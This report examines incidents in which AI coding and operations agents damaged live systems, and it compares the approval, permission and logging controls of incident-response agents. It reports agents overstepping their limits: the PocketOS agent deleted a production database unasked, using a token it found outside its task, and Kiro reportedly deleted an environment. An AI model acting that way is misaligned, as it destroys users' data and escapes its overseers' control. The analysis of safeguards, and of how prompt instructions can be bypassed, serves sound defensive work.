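The fullest account comes from the company's founder. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates to 24 April:

1. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before users see them.
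2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked for this.
4. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
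5. The agent sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request. Railway's API carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

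When Crane asked the agent why, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question that already implies it did something wrong. The deletion request itself, which Railway confirms, is better evidence.

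Crane also writes that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The two rules quoted in the agent's answer forbid guessing and running destructive git commands, which alter the recorded history of a program's code. Neither mentions storage volumes. A more complete list of rules might have helped, but Crane is right on the broader point that an instruction in a prompt can only influence an agent, whereas the hosting company's API can refuse a request.

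### Where Railway's account differs

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume, but he disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full powers. He says that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice of token obvious.

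The limits that Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens might not have prevented the deletion, because they restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains presumably needs access to the live project, which also contained the database. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage.

At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but erased a volume deleted through its API immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the accident. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Yet Crane reports that when he alerted Railway's chief executive, the executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't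 be possible". Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

According to the Cursor documentation that Crane quotes, guardrails can stop an agent's tool calls from destroying production environments. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the guardrails were switched on or whether they cover a web request sent from the command line.

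### How much data came back

PocketOS apparently recovered all its data. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware calls the restoration apparently complete. No outsider seems to have checked, but Crane had already contacted lawyers and publicly criticised Railway, so he had little reason to overlook missing records.

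Many accounts still describe the data loss as permanent. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that significant gaps persist. Both match what Crane wrote before the recovery. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure also seems to come from Crane's post, where he wrote that he had been waiting that long for an answer from Railway. By then he had restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with incomplete records.

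Abdelwahab doesn't identify the copy that Railway used to restore the data. He writes that Railway keeps offsite backups of every customer's data in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups "look unavailable". But according to Railway documentation quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help, and Railway's staff had told another customer that such deletions were permanent, so a team could not have relied on this recovery when deciding what an agent may do.

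### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's database within ten minutes. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the developer was reworking some of the site's pages and had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by the company Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's schema (the structure of its tables), so unlike the PocketOS agent, it didn't need to find a token.

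The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database schema. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. For some comparisons, Prisma replays the project's past changes in a disposable copy called a shadow database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database.

Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users and reviews, and two tables disappeared because the old files did not include them.

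The command's name suggests that it only compares things, so a filter that sorts commands by name could easily class it as a read action. To catch the mistake, a filter would also have to check whether the database address belonged to a live database.

The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped and told the developer. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend instead to carry on after a mistake. The developer recovered most of the lost data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

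The evidence is thinner than for PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* lists three reports, but one is the Reddit post and the other two appear to be commentary on it. One of those two dates the accident to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. Madden's post confirms that the command can do this damage, but he doesn't claim to have inspected the database.

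Madden argues that such accidents are failures of tools, not of agents. He has a commercial reason to say this, since his post promotes a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database. Still, a tool that erases a database without checking its contents is also dangerous when people use it. The developer could also have prevented the damage by giving the agent a database account that cannot delete tables.

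### Kiro and the cost tool

The AWS case from December 2025 is harder to assess because the company disputes the press account. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a *Financial Times* report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed the Kiro coding assistant to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to examine their cloud costs.

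Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company says the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder, the region was in mainland China, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration to compare with the 13 hours. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which explains how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might have been less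 likely to do so.

Amazon also said, according to PC Gamer, that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". If that is right, somebody either approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. Amazon did not make clear in its rebuttal which of these happened, or explain how engineers restored the service. It said it now requires peer review for access to production, so a second engineer has to be involved.

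Rosner-Uddin reported at least two outages linked to AI tools. According to The Decoder, Amazon first said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system, but too little has been published to count it as a confirmed accident.

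### Automation that deleted an active plan

A much larger AWS outage, in October 2025, began when a program without a language model damaged a live system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, the company's database service. DNS translates a name into the network addresses of the machines behind it.

A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the machines each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in different data-centre zones, so updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the names one by one.

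On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the events are those in AWS's summary.

| Event | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|
| Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts work | 99 |
| Enactor A gets delayed while the Planner writes many more plans | 99 |
| Enactor B applies plan 150 to every name | 150 |
| Enactor A, relying on its old check, applies plan 100 | 100 |
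| Enactor B cleans up plans much older than 150 and deletes plan 100 | None |

The main name now had no addresses, so programs that used it could not connect to DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They found the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records after about two and a half hours.

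AWS writes that the Enactors made each update as a transaction, which kept every name on a consistent plan even when several Enactors tried to change it at once. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by AWS engineer Craig Howard, also describes a lock. (It mentions three Enactors in the race, whereas AWS's summary describes two.) Making the Enactors take turns did not help, because Enactor A's check was out of date by the time its turn came. A safer design would repeat the check as part of the write and prevent the deletion of any plan still in use.

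Agents that share a system face the same risk, probably with longer delays. An Enactor usually finishes quickly, but the agents in SREGym took several minutes on average to repair a failure, long enough for someone else to change a component they had already inspected. A lock around the final command would prevent two simultaneous writes but not a write based on old information. The agent would also have to check that the component hadn't changed since the inspection.

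The outage continued long after engineers had repaired the DNS records. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. Its attempts to reconnect timed out and joined a growing queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queue.

Later, health checks began to fail on new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. Automation responded by removing load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) from service, although many were healthy. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic response. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A repair agent that relied on the same checks could also take healthy load balancers out of service.

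The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

### Causes that carry over to incident response

These cases show which permissions and missing checks allowed the damage. None of them involved an orchestrator with separate agents for diagnosis and mitigation, so they can't establish whether such a system would have done better.

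| Case | Task | Permission | Missing check | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | A token the agent found | Confirmation or delay in the API | Live database and access to its backups | Apparently complete, in three days |
| July 2026 | Repairing a schema | Direct access from the developer | Whether the "disposable" database was live | Contents of 22 tables | Most of the content |
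| AWS, December 2025 | "Certain changes" | An engineer's, broader than expected | Mandatory peer review | One cost tool in one region | Service restored |
| AWS, October 2025 | Updating DNS records | Built into the automation | Plan version at the moment of writing | DynamoDB and services that depend on it | DNS repaired by hand |

Systems such as STRATUS and AOI do not give write access to the agents that investigate incidents, but this may not be enough if those agents can reach credentials. The agent at PocketOS found a way to delete storage by reading files, although Crane had not given it one for its task. An investigating agent that can read configuration files or a cluster's secrets might find a token in the same way. If it can also send web requests, it could use the token to delete a volume through the cloud provider's API, and a program that checks only its kubectl commands would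 not stop it.

Agents can also be wrong about which system a command will reach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes another accident, in which Alexey Grigorev wanted Claude Code to remove duplicate resources left by an unfinished setup. He supplied an outdated file describing his infrastructure, which also covered a different live website. The agent used the file to destroy both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records. AWS's support staff restored the data in about a day. An incident-response agent is less likely to confuse a test system with a live one, because it is supposed to work on the live one. But it could confuse two clusters, or follow an equally outdated description of one.

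Some common advice is therefore of limited use in outage response. Antipov repeats recommendations to give agents a separate test database, read-only access by default, and a human check before any command that deletes data. A test database suits a coding agent, but an agent responding to an outage has to repair the live system. Teams that want automatic repairs have to rely on narrower permissions, checks on individual commands, and backups that the agent can't delete.

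Agents may also try to repair something by deleting it. This often works for Kubernetes pods, but it is dangerous for storage because a recreated volume comes back empty. Kiro's reported decision to delete and recreate an environment would be an example of this approach, as would the PocketOS agent's attempt to fix a credential problem by removing a disk.

### Why 188 cases don't give a rate

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count these accidents in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for Cyera, which sells data-security software. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press, online forums and other sources. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, and the headline figure is 188.

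The study defines that figure in one passage as the number of cases in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and in another as the number of cases that directly involved companies' production environments. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases might belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

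The collection also covers much more than agents that damage computer systems, including robotaxis that stranded their passengers and trading agents that lost money. The group most similar to the PocketOS and July accidents contains 65 cases in which agents, mostly coding agents, deleted data, code or cloud resources.

Two of the study's examples have unreliable details. In late May, a month after Railway recovered the data, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some of it. They also present both AWS outages in the *Financial Times* report as fact, without mentioning Amazon's rebuttal. These errors suggest that the manual review sometimes missed later corrections, but they don't invalidate the whole collection.

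Even a perfect count would not give the risk of letting an agent change a live system. Suppose agents carry out $N$ tasks with write access, a fraction $p$ of the tasks cause an accident, and somebody publishes a fraction $q$ of the accidents. The number of published accidents is then

$$C = N \times p \times q$$

The study estimates only $C$. If there were 10 million tasks and people published 10% of the accidents, 188 published cases would mean one accident in about 5,300 tasks. If there were a billion tasks and people published half of the accidents, the rate would be one in about 2.7 million. The same count is therefore consistent with risks that differ by a factor of 500.

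Probably only a small share of accidents become public, and disclosure is certainly uneven. Halamish and Tokarev expect heavy underreporting of leaked secrets and excessive permissions. AWS promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, which would exclude a fault in one cost tool in one region. The December case became public because people spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS and July cases because the people affected posted about them. The Railway customer's loss of a volume on 13 April was reported in a support thread, while the PocketOS deletion eleven days later, by an AI agent that then seemed to confess, became international news.

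The count can't establish a trend in risk either. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but that spread would also have increased $N$. Journalists and developers may also have become more interested in reporting such accidents. The risk per task could have fallen even as published cases increased.

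Published accidents also do not show whether agents are more dangerous than engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Testing that claim would require counting the changes made with and without the tools, and measuring the harm each caused, for similar work. A cloud company could collect these figures from its own logs and incident reviews.

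## What agents may do without human approval

Accident reports don't show how risky it is to let an agent change a live system, so each team has to judge for itself which changes to allow without approval. The products on sale offer quite different choices. AWS's *What's new* lists the changes to its DevOps Agent up to October 2026. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tried out that agent's new ability to make repairs. Microsoft's *Run modes* covers its equivalent, Azure SRE Agent. Middleware (2026), Honeycomb (2026) and Resolve AI described their agents in launch announcements. Somarouthu explains the rules the Kiro team made for its own use.

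| System | Does unasked | Needs approval for | Permissions come from | Log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigates alerts, proposes repairs, opens tickets | Every change to AWS resources | A role for each account, plus a switch that is off by default | Each reasoning step and action, and who approved it |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigates; in Autonomous mode, also makes changes | In Review mode, every change to Azure infrastructure | Access level for each group of resources, mode for each response plan | Conversations and incidents; activity in the cloud's audit logs |
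| Middleware OpsAI | Finds causes; in Auto Fix mode, also repairs Kubernetes faults | In Auto RCA mode, every Kubernetes repair | Choice of mode; no further detail | Not described |
| Honeycomb Team Agents | Work towards a team's goals "within set limits" | Not specified | The "set limits"; no further detail | Not specified |
| Resolve AI Primary On-call | Investigates, closes alerts, makes repairs that team policy permits | Anything outside the policy | Team policies, after a trial for each alert rule | Every investigation and decision |
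| Kiro team's agent | Investigates and posts a diagnosis | The next step after the diagnosis; new playbooks | Read-only AWS accounts and configuration files that engineers review | Every step, with a link from each claim to its query |

Middleware's announcement does not explain how a customer can restrict Auto Fix within a cluster, and Honeycomb's launch summary does not define the limits of Honeycomb's product. A buyer would need this information before giving either product write access.

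### Defaults and gaps

Until August 2026, AWS let its agent open tickets and support cases but make no other changes. On 25 August it added directed actions, operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. An administrator must create a role for changes and switch them on, and an operator must then approve each one. In December AWS introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), so these rules may change.

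Takayama tested the feature on a prepared failure in which a private network had lost its route to the internet. The agent found the problem and wrote a repair plan. Takayama asked it to carry out the plan and pressed Approve, and the application recovered.

Microsoft's defaults are less consistent. A new agent starts in Review mode, in which it proposes a change and waits for someone to approve or deny it. But a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting overrides the agent's. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a team that wants to follow this advice has to change the plan's default.

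The agent's permissions are set separately from its mode, so it may be unable to act even in autonomous mode. Microsoft offers two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. An agent with Reader access can inspect a system, but to change it, the agent must use an Administrator's permissions for that one operation. Microsoft says this applies even when an autonomous agent is responding to an incident. The repair therefore has to wait if no Administrator is available.

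Even in Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further checks, the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. Nobody can unsend an email that wrongly tells customers their data is safe. AWS's agent can have a similar gap, because AWS warns that tools customers connect themselves may lack the controls on its built-in tools.

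Closing an alert changes nothing in the live system, but if Primary On-call closes the alert for a real outage, the agent may not wake an engineer. Resolve AI keeps the customer's existing paging timeouts as an independent safeguard. These should bring in a person if the agent hangs, but probably wouldn't help once it has closed the alert.

Several agents can also cause trouble by all taking the same action, even if it would be harmless when taken once. Ten of the Kiro team's agents may investigate one outage at once, and each may decide to file a ticket alerting another team. A shared tracker lets only one of them file it.

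### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

An instruction such as "never delete a storage volume" is text in the model's context, alongside logs, tickets and other material. It makes a deletion less likely, but the model can misinterpret it, give it too little weight or fail to identify a command as a deletion. The cloud provider enforces permissions when it receives the agent's request. Ordinary software checks the request against the rules for the agent's credential and refuses it if they don't allow it, whatever reasoning led to the request.

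Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They say that if a user isn't allowed to see a record, the system should therefore withhold it from the model, instead of giving it to the model with an instruction to keep it secret.

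Outsiders can mislead an agent by influencing some of the telemetry it reads. AWS says a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data in the same context. It recommends giving only read access to any agent that handles untrusted content and leaving trusted actions to another agent. AOI follows a similar principle by separating the Probe from the Executor. A permission check still works when an agent has been misled, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

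AWS's directed actions combine several enforced limits. Let $R$ be the set of operations that the customer's role allows, $L$ the set that AWS supports for directed actions, and $S$ the set in the temporary credentials for one approved change. The agent can perform only the operations in

$$E = R \cap S, \qquad S \subseteq L$$

AWS's ready-made role allows almost everything except identity and credential management, which Takayama found surprising given how carefully AWS limits read access. But the role only sets the maximum permissions. If an operator approves a new network route, the credentials for that change cover only that route.

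AWS also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and an operator approves them. The agent won't delete resources such as servers, storage buckets or database tables, and it won't alter the boundaries on its own permissions. Operators have to delete resources with their own credentials. By contrast, Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* says the Azure agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, so customers depend more on the permissions and checks they set up themselves.

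Strict limits can also block good repairs. In another test, Takayama made a database unreachable by deleting a firewall rule. The agent proposed adding a rule to let traffic in, and Takayama asked it to go ahead. The role allowed the operation, but AWS's list of supported operations did not include it, so AWS blocked the repair and a person would have had to restore the rule by hand.

Permissions also don't prevent an agent from misjudging when to use them. An agent with permission to restart a service can do so at a bad time. AWS is trying to address part of this problem with Greenlight, a service that derives rules from a company's business processes, security policies and its agents' past behaviour. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that Greenlight enforces these rules outside the environment where the agents run, so the agents can't bypass them. People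 will still need to review the derived rules, since an agent's past behaviour may include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Limiting the damage from a bad action

In a post summarised in thenote.app's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Microsoft's Azure team assumes that an agent will eventually make a mistake, so the practical question is how much damage one mistake can do.

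**Narrow credentials** limit which systems a mistake can affect. AWS advises customers to give its agent read-only permissions, restrict them to specific resources and audit them regularly. A team that also wants automatic restarts could allow them for only three named web services. After a wrong diagnosis, the agent could then interrupt those services but couldn't change or restart the database. To avoid an accident like the one at PocketOS, the team also has to keep stronger credentials out of files the agent can read.

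Agents that work together need separate credentials so that each can have different permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a new AWS service, IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. A cloud administrator could let the mitigation agent restart a service while refusing the same request from the diagnosis agent. If the two agents shared an engineer's account, the cloud couldn't distinguish between them.

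**Dry runs** catch some mistakes before they take effect. A Kubernetes dry run can show that a command is malformed or that the cluster would reject it, but not whether the change would end the outage. Agents can learn more by testing the change on a copy of the system. AWS has previewed a feature that lets agents test changes on isolated copies of a live database, with sensitive data masked. Such a test could reveal that a change empties a table, although it might not show how the change behaves under real traffic.

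After a rehearsal, a team can apply the change to a small part of the live system before the rest, a step engineers call a canary. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues propose canaries for agents' actions that change the system, with a trigger that reverses the change if something goes wrong. Their scheme also sets a budget for the agent's actions at each level of autonomy, so an agent can't keep trying repairs indefinitely.

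**Separate backups** help when these other measures fail. A backup is separate only if the agent can't delete it with its own credentials or any others it might find. One way to do this is to store the backup in another account with its own login. Restoring it still loses everything written since the last copy, which could be almost a day's work if the team makes one each night.

Delta Air Lines has built a kill switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch could stop an agent that keeps making bad changes, but it might act too late to prevent a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

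### The case for fewer approvals

Waiting for human approval can prolong an outage. At the $5,200 a minute that Kuaishou estimated for one of its own outages, a five-minute wait would cost $26,000. New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring software, puts the average cost of high-impact outages at $74 million per business each year, but that figure can't be converted into a cost per minute without knowing how long the outages lasted.

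Engineers may also get more alerts than they can handle. In an interview reported by Stevens, NeuBird's president said some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, and one had a 900-person Slack channel just for sorting incidents. A million alerts a day is almost 12 a second, so people can't examine each one. But most alerts don't call for a change to the live system, and software can group and investigate them with read access alone. The volume of alerts is therefore a stronger argument for automatic triage than for automatic repairs.

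AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that companies make agents less useful by supervising them and approving their actions one at a time. He has a commercial reason to say so, but an agent can't repair anything overnight if it has to wait for someone to wake up and approve the repair.

Approval is also a weaker safeguard if people accept whatever the agent shows them. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the agent attributes a slow service to high memory usage, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The message includes no evidence that memory is the cause. In SREGym, agents more than once attributed outages to memory when they had other causes. A tired engineer would have to open the investigation to notice such a mistake, which takes much more effort than pressing Approve.

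The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Approving repairs is slightly different because the engineer has to decide on each request. But if 99 of the last 100 requests were correct, the engineer has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

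A New Relic survey on AI-written code gives some indirect support to this worry. In the survey, 94% of leaders rated the code as higher quality at review time, but 78% reported more incidents after deployment. These results suggest that a favourable review is a poor guide to how code will behave in production. They don't prove that reviewers missed more faults, because companies may have released more code.

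### When a five-minute wait is worth it

A simple calculation can show when approval shortens outages on average. Let $d$ be the delay that approval adds to each repair, $p$ the share of proposed repairs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the approver catches, and $x$ the extra outage that each wrong repair would cause. Approval saves time if

$$d < p \times c \times x$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that approval takes five minutes, 10% of proposed repairs are wrong, and each wrong repair would prolong the outage by 120 minutes. An approver who catches 80% of the errors saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes per repair, which is more than the five-minute delay. An approver who catches only 30% saves 3.6 minutes, so outages become longer on average. To break even, the approver must catch 5/12 of the errors, or about 42%.

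Whether approval saves time depends just as much on the agent's error rate and the approver's response time. With the careful approver, approval stops saving time once fewer than about 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong. If the approver takes 30 minutes to respond, approval can't save time even if they catch every error, because errors add only 12 minutes per repair on average. The formula also leaves out good repairs that the approver wrongly rejects, which would make approval less worthwhile.

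Of these quantities, $c$ is probably the hardest to estimate, because nobody counts the errors that approvers miss. A team could measure it by occasionally sending approvers deliberately wrong proposals that software blocks from running. This would also give engineers a reason to read each request carefully.

### Why irreversible loss changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes that a mistake costs only time. Now suppose that one repair in 10,000 would permanently destroy important data, and that the company considers this as bad as 100,000 minutes of outage, or about ten weeks. The condition becomes

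$$d < c \times (p \times x + q \times L)$$

where $q$ is the chance of permanent loss and $L$ is its cost in minutes of outage. The new term adds 100,000/10,000 = 10 minutes to the expected cost of each repair. If the inattentive approver also catches 30% of these destructive actions, approval now saves 0.3 × (12 + 10) = 6.6 minutes per repair, which is more than the five-minute delay.

Comparing average losses may still understate the case for requiring approval. A tiny chance of disaster can have the same average loss as a steady delay of a few minutes, but a company that loses all its customer records may not survive long enough to benefit from faster repairs.

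A team can avoid most of the delay by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. If one repair in 50 is irreversible, a five-minute wait for approval adds an average of 0.1 minutes per repair. In the example, if irreversible actions cause all the permanent losses, even the inattentive approver prevents losses equivalent to three minutes. An engineer who receives only a few requests may also examine them more carefully. AWS's security advice and the post by Microsoft's Azure team both recommend human review for irreversible actions.

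Requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on software that can recognise them. The Prisma command that emptied a live database in July 2026 looked like a harmless comparison. Listing the actions an agent may take alone, and requiring approval for everything else, would be safer than relying on a list of dangerous actions that may be incomplete.

### Unfamiliar failures

Approval is also useful when an agent faces a failure it doesn't understand. No agent in SREGym diagnosed the faulty disk, but an experienced engineer might have caught the mistake. However, the approver needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with the agent, and an unfamiliar failure may confuse them too.

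Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode, observing the agent for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action that engineers consistently approve. This is sensible for common problems, but a failure that happens once a year on average has only about a 7% chance of occurring during a four-week trial. The trial also measures how often engineers agree with the agent rather than how often it is right, so the agent will seem trustworthy if they approve its requests without checking them.

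Resolve AI's trial avoids some of this problem. The company has its Primary On-call agent work on every page for the alerts a team knows best and record what it would have done, while engineers continue to respond. The engineers can then compare the agent's decisions with cases where they already know the answer. The agent takes over only for alert rules where it has done well. But the same alert rule can fire for different causes. An alert for slow responses might fire 50 times because of heavy traffic and the next time because of a failing disk, and the agent's record on the first 50 would be of little use in predicting how well it handles the disk failure.

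### Accountability

Requiring approval makes a particular person responsible for a change. AWS records which operator approved each action, and Microsoft lets only Administrators approve actions. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a fix but can't carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role has reviewed it.

Logging who approved an agent's change helps after an accident, but it doesn't show that the approver understood the change. If a company gives an engineer only two minutes and a one-line summary to review a change, it is unfair to hold that engineer solely responsible for the result. The people who chose the agent's permissions and wrote its approval rules share the responsibility, so the company should record their decisions too.

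When no human approves an agent's actions, investigators depend more on the agent's own log. AWS keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action, which the agent can't alter afterwards. The recorded commands are good evidence of what the agent did, but the recorded reasoning, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weaker evidence of why it did it.

### Engineers who only supervise

Bainbridge argues that automation can take away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to deal with the hardest situations after long periods of doing little. On-call engineers could end up in the same position. If agents fix simple faults such as wrong port numbers and failed restarts, a new engineer may have to diagnose a retry storm without ever having traced a simple fault.

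Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the model developer Anthropic, also raises this concern in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, which discusses how to use AI in on-call work without eroding human expertise. He argues that automated responders still can't replace human judgment. If he is right, companies will need skilled engineers for the incidents that agents can't resolve.

The loss of skill is a reason to keep engineers involved, but it isn't a strong argument for requiring their approval. An engineer who spends a shift approving an agent's diagnoses gets little practice at making them. It would be better for engineers to handle some incidents without the agent, or to write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's. Engineers get this practice in Resolve AI's trial, but only until the agent takes over.
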